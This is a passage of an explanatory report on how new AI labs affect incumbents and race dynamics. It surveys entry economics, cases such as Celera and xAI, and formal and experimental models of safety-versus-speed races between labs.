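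The three groups are weak evidence of convergence because each covers very different work. For example, the only one of the nine companies with a profit makes robot hands. The loss of researchers to startups is also still small. SSI has just over 50 employees and Discovery Loop has 43, while Zeki found 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. Losing Dean or Silver surely matters more to Google than losing most other researchers, but Google still has plenty of people to continue the work.

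The supporters' case is strongest for Ineffable, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes, because other researchers could learn from their failures if the labs publish. It's weaker for Reflection, whose plan now resembles DeepSeek's, and for Discovery Loop, which has the same goal as the largest labs. Outsiders can't tell which group SSI belongs in until it publishes its method or releases a model.

### What would count as redirecting the field

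Earlier labs took a median of two and a half years from founding to arrival. At that pace, SSI would arrive in December 2026, AMI Labs in the middle of 2028 and Discovery Loop in early 2029. Their lack of published results so far is therefore weak evidence that their ideas don't work.

It would be good evidence that a new lab had redirected research if outside groups repeated its result and several incumbents then moved many of their researchers and chips to its method within a year. For Flapping Airplanes, that result could be matching a leading model with a hundredth of the training data. For Ineffable, it would be an agent that learned a wide range of useful skills with almost no human examples. For AMI Labs, it might be a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs in an ordinary house after a few hours of practice. A high valuation wouldn't show that a lab had redirected research, and neither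 would a top benchmark score from a familiar kind of model.

Researchers would also need to check what the large labs were doing just before the result. This would be easiest for a method that those labs had dropped or never funded properly, and hardest for automated research. If Discovery Loop succeeds in 2029, Google and OpenAI will probably have been spending heavily on the same goal for years, and it may be impossible to tell how much sooner they reached it because of a new competitor.

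## What does the economics of entry predict?

Economic research on how established companies respond to a new competitor suggests that a new AI lab will push the labs nearest to it to innovate more, while labs far behind may give up. It also suggests that more labs will not necessarily make research more varied, because rivals tend to choose the same projects. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturing and biology, and AI differs from both in how much it costs to enter and how quickly rivals can copy.

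### Hold back or spend more?

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million a year from its product. If it also sold a better one, its profit would rise to only $150 million, because many buyers would switch from the old product. An entrant selling the better product would make $90 million and leave the incumbent with $30 million.

An incumbent that feels safe gains only $50 million a year by innovating, while the entrant gains $90 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $70 million a year, only the entrant will pay for it. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the incumbent would partly be replacing its own profits. The idea goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

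Once the incumbent expects the entrant to succeed, however, it has to choose between earning $150 million and earning $30 million. That difference of $120 million is more than the entrant has at stake. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It holds whenever one company selling both products would earn more than two competitors combined, which is usually true because competitors cut prices. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) discussed the implication that a monopolist who is bad at research may still outspend more efficient rivals.

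Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends more is certain to win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in models of this kind, even a tiny lead is enough to keep a rival out. Real research is less predictable. While both companies are still trying, the incumbent keeps earning its $100 million, so it has less reason to hurry and may invest less than the entrant.

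The replacement effect can also reverse when the innovation is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist may then have more to gain than a newcomer, who must compete with the old product. In the example, if that competition cut the entrant's profit to $40 million, even a safe incumbent would gain more from innovating than the entrant would.

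Google's behaviour before ChatGPT fits the replacement effect quite well. The company had a conversational model, LaMDA, but a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced clicks on its search advertisements. OpenAI had no search advertising business to lose. After ChatGPT came out, withholding a chatbot no longer protected Google's search revenue, and Google began spending to defend its position. But Google also risked its reputation if its chatbot gave false or offensive answers, so the replacement effect may not fully explain its earlier caution.

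### Foreign entry into British industry

We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. The best-known evidence comes from a study of Britain by Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009). *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* examines what British companies did when foreign firms opened new plants in their industry, using data on 5,161 domestic factories and other sites in 180 industries between 1987 and 1993. It measures entry by the share of an industry's workers employed at the new foreign plants, and distance from the frontier by comparing the industry's output per worker with that of its U.S. counterpart.

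Foreign firms choose where to enter, and they may avoid industries where local companies are about to improve. A simple comparison would then mix the effect of entry with the reasons for it. To avoid this, Aghion and colleagues looked only at the part of entry that policy changes could explain. These changes, such as the European single market, privatisations and interventions by competition authorities, made entry easier in some industries than in others.

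In their main estimate, the effect of entry on a site's later productivity growth was:

effect = 0.029 − 0.073 × distance from the frontier

The table shows what this means for a one-standard-deviation increase in entry, which is half a percentage point of an industry's employment.

| Position of the industry | Change in incumbents' productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Near the frontier (10th percentile of distance) | +2.0 percentage points |
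| Median distance | +0.7 points |
| Far behind (90th percentile) | −0.6 points |

Average growth was only 1.1% a year, so these effects are large. Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern by the incumbents' chances of survival. A company near the frontier can keep its market by innovating, so the threat of entry makes it try harder, while a company far behind expects to lose anyway and has less reason to invest. Separate data on 174 listed companies showed a similar pattern for patents, which suggests that the incumbents were inventing and not just copying the newcomers.

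New domestic firms had no measurable effect on incumbents. The new firms' plants were about a tenth the size of the foreign entrants' plants, and few of these firms used the most advanced technology. If the same is true of AI, most of the startups founded since 2024 won't affect the big labs through competition until they get close to the frontier, although they can still hire people away from them. This would also explain why OpenAI's rivals responded so much more strongly to GPT-3 and ChatGPT than to its founding.

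The prediction looks right for leading labs. Google was close enough to OpenAI in 2022 to match it, and responded by reorganising its research. OpenAI later responded to Google's Gemini 3.

Some weaker labs did drop out. The Chinese startup 01.AI stopped pretraining its own large models and by March 2025 was selling services built on DeepSeek's, though it had started to pull back from pretraining before R1 came out. Meta instead spent heavily to catch up after Llama 4 disappointed users. Whether a lab drops out seems to depend as much on its money as on its distance from the frontier. Meta could pay for a second attempt out of its advertising profits, while most trailing startups can't afford one.

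### Celera and the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a rival company, soon named Celera, that aimed to sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project had a budget of around $3 billion, though this also covered mapping, technology and work on other organisms.

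The public project changed its timetable twice in the next ten months.

| | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before Celera | No date set | 2005 |
| Plan of October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Actual | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, sharply increased its funding for the Sanger Centre, the main British laboratory in the Human Genome Project.

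The public project kept its own method, which was to divide the genome into large pieces whose positions it knew and then break up each piece. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to put them back together. The public project did change its plan. It now aimed for a rough draft of the whole genome before finishing any one part, and it concentrated the work in five large centres. The draft it published in 2001 had about 150,000 gaps, which fell to fewer than 400 in the finished version.

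Its data policy hardly changed either. Since 1996 the project's laboratories had agreed to release new sequence within 24 hours, and they kept doing so even though Celera could use the data in its own assembly. In 2023, by contrast, Google restricted its papers because OpenAI was learning from them. The public project probably stayed open because its main aim was to keep the genome free for everyone, which secrecy would have defeated. Celera restricted commercial use of its own data. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that this reduced follow-up research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

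Celera clearly caused the new deadlines, but it wasn't responsible for all of the time saved. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, two leaders of the public project, had proposed a faster and rougher approach in the mid-1990s. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, and Perkin-Elmer sold the new ones to both sides. The finished sequence arrived two years before its original 2005 target, so Celera probably sped it up by at most two years, unless the project would otherwise have missed that target.

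### Why rivals choose the same projects

Entry may also change what everyone works on. Suppose two labs can each choose between a popular project worth $300 million and a neglected one worth $150 million. A lab working alone on either project has a 37.5% chance of solving it. If both labs work on the same project, the chance that it gets solved rises only to 50%, because much of their work overlaps, and each lab is equally likely to solve it first.

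| Choice | First lab expects | Second lab expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the popular project | $75 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| The second lab switches to the neglected project | $112.5 million | $56 million | $169 million |

Society would do better if the two labs worked on different projects, but neither wants to switch to the neglected one. The probabilities come from an example in Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), but the neglected project is worth more here than in the original, to show the problem in a single round.

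Hopenhayn and Squintani think the larger losses appear over time. If the popular problem isn't solved this year, somebody can still solve it next year, so there is less need for everyone to work on it now. A competing lab ignores this, because next year's prize will probably go to somebody else. Patents don't help, because they reward solutions and don't give anyone ownership of an unsolved problem. In the simpler version of their model, where researchers stay on one project, better coordination would raise the total value of research by at most about 20%.

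Crowding also pushes labs towards quick results. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) considers companies choosing between a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 and the drug 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first therefore gives a total value of 13, compared with 11 for the drug first, but the drug is easier to develop.

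In their model, the extra temptation to choose the quick project is:

(number of firms − 1) × (speed of drug × value of drug − speed of vaccine × value of vaccine)

The speeds are the chances of success per unit of time. If they are 0.6 a year for the drug and 0.3 for the vaccine, the second bracket is 3.6 − 3, or 0.6. The temptation is then 0.6 with two firms and 6 with 11. Each firm knows that if it works on the vaccine, one of the others will probably develop the drug, which is easier.

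Bryan and colleagues then applied the model to the first six months of Covid-19, before governments offered large subsidies. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if the goal had been to maximize the benefit to society. Most of the gap arose because firms could expect to keep only part of a vaccine's social value. Racing accounted for a much smaller share, so the estimates are evidence that racing has an effect, but not that it is the main one.

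After DeepSeek released R1, many groups published small improvements to its training method, which were quick to produce and easy to test. Leading labs also lose first place on benchmarks within weeks or months, which reduces the reward for a slow, ambitious project. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models this effect for companies that use AI in their research. In the model, AI makes ambitious work easier but also helps rivals replace each innovation sooner, and beyond some point companies choose smaller advances.

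These models mostly assume that competitors are equally capable, but AI labs differ in their resources. In the example above, if the second lab had so little compute that it would win the race on the popular project only one time in ten, it would expect $15 million from that project and up to $56 million from the neglected one, so it would switch. This fits the unusual research bets of AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes. It also suggests that a new lab may choose more conventional research as it gets richer.

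### Faster and worse protein structures

Rivals who choose the same project may also do it badly. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each structure comes with dates and objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data, so researchers can judge the quality of the work separately from its importance.

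The main sample contained 20,434 newly solved protein structures. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams working on the more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be racing another team. They finished around two and a half months sooner, on projects that normally took 1.8 years, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

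Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for their size and complexity changed the quality result by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, the loss of quality on promising proteins was smaller, which is good evidence that competition, not difficulty, caused much of the loss.

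Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. But this usually required a new experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The reward for winning these races was also fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention.

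Biologists also published a rough draft of the human genome first and corrected it later. AI labs can fix a flawed model more cheaply than a biologist can repeat an experiment, since they release new versions every few months anyway. But millions of people may use the flawed version in the meantime.

### What is different about AI?

Unlike a foreign manufacturer opening a plant in Britain, most new AI labs start without working technology or the money to use it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy won't keep new labs out for long, but that control of six other things labs need will: computing power, the ability to run models for users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the feedback that a popular product collects from its users.

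Their view of secrecy has held up well. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. Such fast imitation makes entry easier, but it also means a new lab can't rely on one good idea to protect it from competitors. Both the incumbent and the entrant in the profit example would have less reason to innovate if a third company could copy the product within months.

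Compute is a much greater barrier. Celera needed about $300 million for its whole project, which Anthropic spends in a few days. Few of the researchers who could lead a frontier lab can raise money on that scale. A field with such high costs may therefore have too few serious entrants, even if those entrants crowd into the same projects.

The cloud companies that rent out computing power have usually been willing to sell it to competing AI labs, even though they own or invest in labs themselves and could refuse. Google began renting computing power to OpenAI again in 2025, although ChatGPT threatened its search business, and it has invested in Anthropic and sold it chips. Like Perkin-Elmer with its sequencing machines, a cloud company can profit whichever lab wins. A new lab is at greater risk when chips are scarce, because a supplier may then serve its own researchers and largest customers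 first.

Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to control the best models and startups to build services on top of them. They thought the main hope for openness was a "rogue" giant, probably Meta, that would give its models away to weaken its rivals. Chinese labs, several of them startups, have since taken over much of that role, which suggests that Azoulay and colleagues underestimated how close a newcomer could get to the frontier. But they were largely right about concentration at the very top, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead.

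### How xAI bought its way to the frontier

Elon Musk's xAI dealt with the compute barrier by building its own data centre quickly. In 2024 it converted a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By its own account, this took 122 days, and doubling the number of chips took another 92. At roughly $30,000 each, the first 100,000 would have cost about $3 billion. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines, which led to a dispute with environmental groups over air pollution permits.

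xAI trained Grok 3 at the site and so caught up with the leading labs in under two years. The chips can't take all the credit, since it also had an established method to follow and experienced researchers from other labs.

xAI resembled the foreign entrants in the British study more than most new labs do, since it arrived with a great deal of capital and a familiar technology. Its clearest effect on rivals was on construction. In 2025 Meta began housing chips in tent-like buildings to save time, and the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed this to xAI's example. It is harder to find a research method that other labs took from xAI.

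The early spending did not give xAI a lasting lead either. By the end of 2025, its main American rivals probably had more computing power, and when Artificial Analysis named the four highest-scoring labs in October 2026, xAI was not among them.

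## Does a race with more labs become faster and riskier?

Most formal models of AI races predict that more labs make development faster and more dangerous. The first rival probably makes the most difference. The effect of a fourth or fifth lab depends on how the model divides the danger among the labs.

The economics of market entry leaves out a danger that all competitors share. If an accident at one lab could ruin every lab, each lab considers only part of the harm it might cause when deciding how careful to be. Nobody has observed such an accident, so the argument rests mostly on theory, with some evidence from games.

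### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

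When μ is high, skill decides the race, but when it is low, a team can win by cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But it also becomes more likely to spoil a victory it would have had anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

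s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams therefore means less safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race riskier here because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks, while a team that knows nothing can't tell when it is in either situation.

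More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Extra teams are most dangerous when cutting corners helps a lot, as with μ = 1, where the chance of disaster rises from 56% to 72%.

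Later work casts doubt on the result about knowledge. Emery-Xu reports in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that races are usually less risky when competitors know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when a lead is highly decisive. Competitors who discover a large gap between them compete less, but those who find they are close may cut safety drastically.

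### How long will a racing lab wait?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophic failure or loss of control during this period would wipe out every lab's reward.

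Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. It always spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems. With the model's inputs, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, so delay usually helps. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only add danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

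The derivation uses six symbols:

- N is the number of labs.
- V is the hazard that one more month of delay would save if every lab waited. Hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period. A V of 1% means that the total falls by 0.01.
- r is the discount rate, the proportion of its reward's value that a lab loses by waiting a month.
- Π is the prize for winning commercial leadership.
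- B is what each lab is worth without the prize, if there is no catastrophe.
- κ measures how much arriving early helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.

A lab's expected reward is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the discount for its arrival date, multiplied by B plus its chance of winning Π. Suppose N equal labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. As proportions of its expected reward, the effects are:

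1. The lab gains V ÷ N from greater safety, because its own systems account for only 1/N of the total hazard.
2. It loses r because its reward comes later.
3. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, falls by about κ(N − 1) ÷ N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the expected reward of Π/N + B gives a loss of κ(N − 1)Π ÷ [N(Π + NB)].

The lab accepts the delay if the gain at least equals the two losses. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition:

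V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π ÷ (Π + NB)

The right-hand side is the lab's threshold. A rule that delayed every lab together would need only V ≥ r, because the whole hazard would fall and no lab would fall behind the others.

### Two, three and four labs

In the published case, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and Π is three times B. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three labs, the first part of the hurdle is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or 7.5%. The total hurdle is about 8.3%.

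| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The share of compute spent on research varies far more than the time to takeoff, because extra compute has diminishing returns and a slower lab benefits from the chips it acquires in the meantime. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1 months.

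These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of what real labs will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The row for three labs therefore repeats the assumptions, and the results are how the other rows differ from it.

The 95% figure is also an artificial limit. It leaves nothing for customers, whose payments aren't included in the model. Real labs need that revenue, partly to buy more chips. In the published case, a fifth lab makes no difference only because four labs have already reached the limit.

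The conclusions also depend on the assumed danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs is 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If racing at full speed carries less than about a 12% chance, no value of κ makes the labs stop at 50%, because discounting and the shared danger are enough to move them past 50%.

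The contest and the shared danger also reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much of the race each one causes. In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes only 39%.

### What does another lab add to the danger?

The published case assumes that the total hazard stays the same when a lab joins, provided that all labs spend the same share on research, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of it. Counting both discounting and the contest, a month's head start is worth 2.75% to each lab when there are three, but only 2.66% when there are four. The hurdle still rises with the fourth lab, but only because, under this assumption, each lab counts a quarter of the hazard instead of a third.

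A real entrant doesn't make other labs' systems any safer. Gan therefore also tries fixing the hazard of each lab at one-third of the original three-lab total. The condition becomes:

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π ÷ (Π + NB)

With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each may do less research as more join. Total risk still rises in all the calibrated cases as the number of labs grows from one to five, because each lab is a new source of danger. This version seems more realistic, and it supports the claim that more labs make the race riskier better than the claim that they make it faster.

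Both versions assume that each new lab gets as much compute as the others without taking any from them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and that each firm splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so the industry moves faster and the result is more dangerous. This better describes a period when chips are scarce, as they are in late 2026, although chip production is growing.

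In their model, a firm expects to benefit from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they race "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

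Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, while with many firms they increase the danger. Restricting chips could therefore backfire if only a few labs were racing.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a rather different result. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional players make the others less reckless. The two models differ on the effect of a third or fourth competitor, but in both the danger comes from rivalry itself.

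Gan's main formula also gives the first rival the largest effect. A lab with no rivals has a hurdle of 0.25%. One rival raises it to 5.0%, a second adds 3.3 percentage points, and a third adds 2.3. OpenAI's founding may not have had this first-rival effect, because DeepMind already had competition from Google Brain and Facebook, and OpenAI was too far behind in its first years to threaten anyone's lead. It could have mattered more than most later foundings if DeepMind had been the only serious contender, as OpenAI's founders believed.

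That objection applies to most new labs. In these models, competitors start out equal or nearly equal, but even the successful labs took time to reach the frontier. N should therefore count only labs near the frontier, and few or none of the startups founded since 2024 would change it yet.

### Can two labs slow down together?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real labs can watch each other and react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed pacing frontier development.

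In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability rises.

If two firms both race at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival will race anyway, the firm gains more from racing, (1 − g)α, because slowing down won't stop the rival. The firms' choices depend on how these gains compare with the effective hazard, which is the rising danger of a race expressed as a single constant rate.

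For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two gains are 0.5 and 1.0. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing. Between 0.5 and 1.0, they may race or pace. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1.0, the firms can still sustain a safe pace but won't race constantly, because the leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

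Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Labs often use new models internally before they release them, so a lab that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, if the hazard's maximum is also low enough, labs keep to the safe pace only when the delay before release is short. This reverses the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals was dangerous. Knowing what a rival is doing helps labs because they can respond to it.

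Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't show what a third would do. It suggests that an entrant could catch up without adding danger, because risk in the model depends only on the most capable system. In the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. In Gan's model, however, every lab's own systems are dangerous. The real risk is probably somewhere between the two models, since a trailing lab's systems can still cause harm, but the most capable systems are likely to be the hardest to control.

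Without an agreement, one careful lab achieves much less. In Gan's three-lab case, if one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because they find that a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down as well.

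Who is right may depend on the number of labs. In Gan's model, when the labs are nearly level and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. If Π is three times B, the threshold is exactly three labs. With two labs, the other would also slow down, and with four, the others would speed up.

Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the reason to race either. Gan finds that if all three labs had to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would raise capability research to the remaining 75% and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

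### Would publishing everything stop the race?

Gan finds that openness slows a race in an ideal case where every lab publishes all its capability findings at once, even though every lab could use the others' discoveries.

When all the labs share one frontier, they arrive together, so none can gain a head start and the contest disappears. The shared danger also stops distorting their choices. If one of the N labs does extra research, it brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the total hazard, each by 1/N as much as if all the labs had done it. These fractions cancel, so the lab weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit. Its condition is V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, and average research falls to 0.06% of compute.

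In practice, labs never publish this completely, and even a short delay brings back part of the contest. With κ at 0.075, a six-month head start, the length of DeepMind's reported embargo, multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by nearly 1.6. Labs also keep some research private, as even DeepSeek did with R1. The model leaves out the fact that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

The result also assumes that the danger comes from labs losing control of their own systems. If the danger came from people misusing powerful AI, publishing everything could make it much worse. A leading lab would also have little reason to take part, because it would give up its chance to stay ahead.

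Partial openness could still matter if it makes a lead less valuable. If κ were half as large, Gan's three labs would take 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If a fourth lab then joined and published so much that κ halved, the hurdle would be 5.8%, lower than the 8.3% for the original three. An entrant like DeepSeek might therefore slow this kind of race, but only if its rivals believed that others would soon copy whatever they achieved. There was little sign of this after R1, as the largest companies kept raising their spending, perhaps because a lead of a few months is still worth a lot of money.

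### How do people behave in a race?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe option moved a player forward one step, and the unsafe option moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds.

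Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. People in the 90% group were no more careful than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of how much risk people liked to take didn't predict their choices. Behaviour did differ in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to a figure caption, unsafe choices were rarer in that group, while the regression estimates imply they were more common.

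The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had just made one. If labs behave similarly, one reckless new lab could lead careful established labs to take more risks.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices when both players had been safe in the previous round, but this was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The rules also encouraged players to gamble when they were behind, because a setback could hit only a winner or someone who tied, whereas a real lab that is behind can still have an accident.

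The experiment also can't show whether more competitors make a race riskier, because it always had two players. Nobody played without a rival, so it doesn't measure the effect of having one either. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the models are about a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

Role-playing exercises include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The companies usually ended up racing. They emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in private, and they seldom cooperated unless a government stepped in. These findings are the impressions of three people who ran the sessions, and the racing is unsurprising because the game was built around a race. More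 surprisingly, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. If that happened in reality, arriving first might be worth much less than the labs had believed when they decided to hurry.

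## How much did OpenAI speed up AI progress?

OpenAI probably brought large language models and popular chatbots forward by six months to two years. Its effect on when very advanced AI arrives is probably smaller, perhaps a few months to a little over a year, because anyone who started later would have had cheaper chips and better methods. Nobody can measure either effect. Published guesses range from a few months to more than a decade, partly because people estimate different things.

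### Why a head start can shrink

People who say OpenAI sped up AI may mean that products such as ChatGPT appeared earlier, that the whole field moved faster afterwards, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive sooner. These effects can differ a lot in size.

Suppose AGI needs 40 units of progress. Cheaper chips and other groups' research add three units a year whatever OpenAI does. Rising spending on large models adds one more, but only once someone has shown that such models are worth the money. If OpenAI shows this in year 0, the field makes four units of progress a year and reaches AGI in year 10.

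Now suppose OpenAI doesn't exist and nobody else shows it until year 2. By then the field has made six units of progress. The other 34 take eight and a half years, so AGI arrives in year 10.5. The two-year head start shrinks to six months because the late starters benefit from two years of cheaper computing and better algorithms.

The general rule in this example is:

delay to AGI = head start × share of progress that waits for the demonstration

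| Progress that waits | AGI arrives without OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in 4 | Year 10.5 | 6 months |
| 2 units in 4 | Year 11 | 1 year |
| 3 units in 4 | Year 11.5 | 18 months |

Late starters would lose even less time if investors gave them large budgets straight away, instead of increasing budgets over several years as they actually did.

Unlike a head start, a lasting increase in pace saves more time the longer it continues. If OpenAI made the whole field permanently 10% faster, ten years of work would take about nine years and one month. The effect on pace could therefore eventually matter more than the head start, though it's harder to observe.

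### Guesses from months to decades

In *Elon Musk on AI*, a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk (2026) said that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic later came, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", and that he hadn't really intended them. He didn't estimate the size of the speedup. He also said he could see no way to stop AI's momentum and that "all roads lead to acceleration". If that's right, AI would have advanced quickly without OpenAI too, and OpenAI sped it up less than his first remark suggests.

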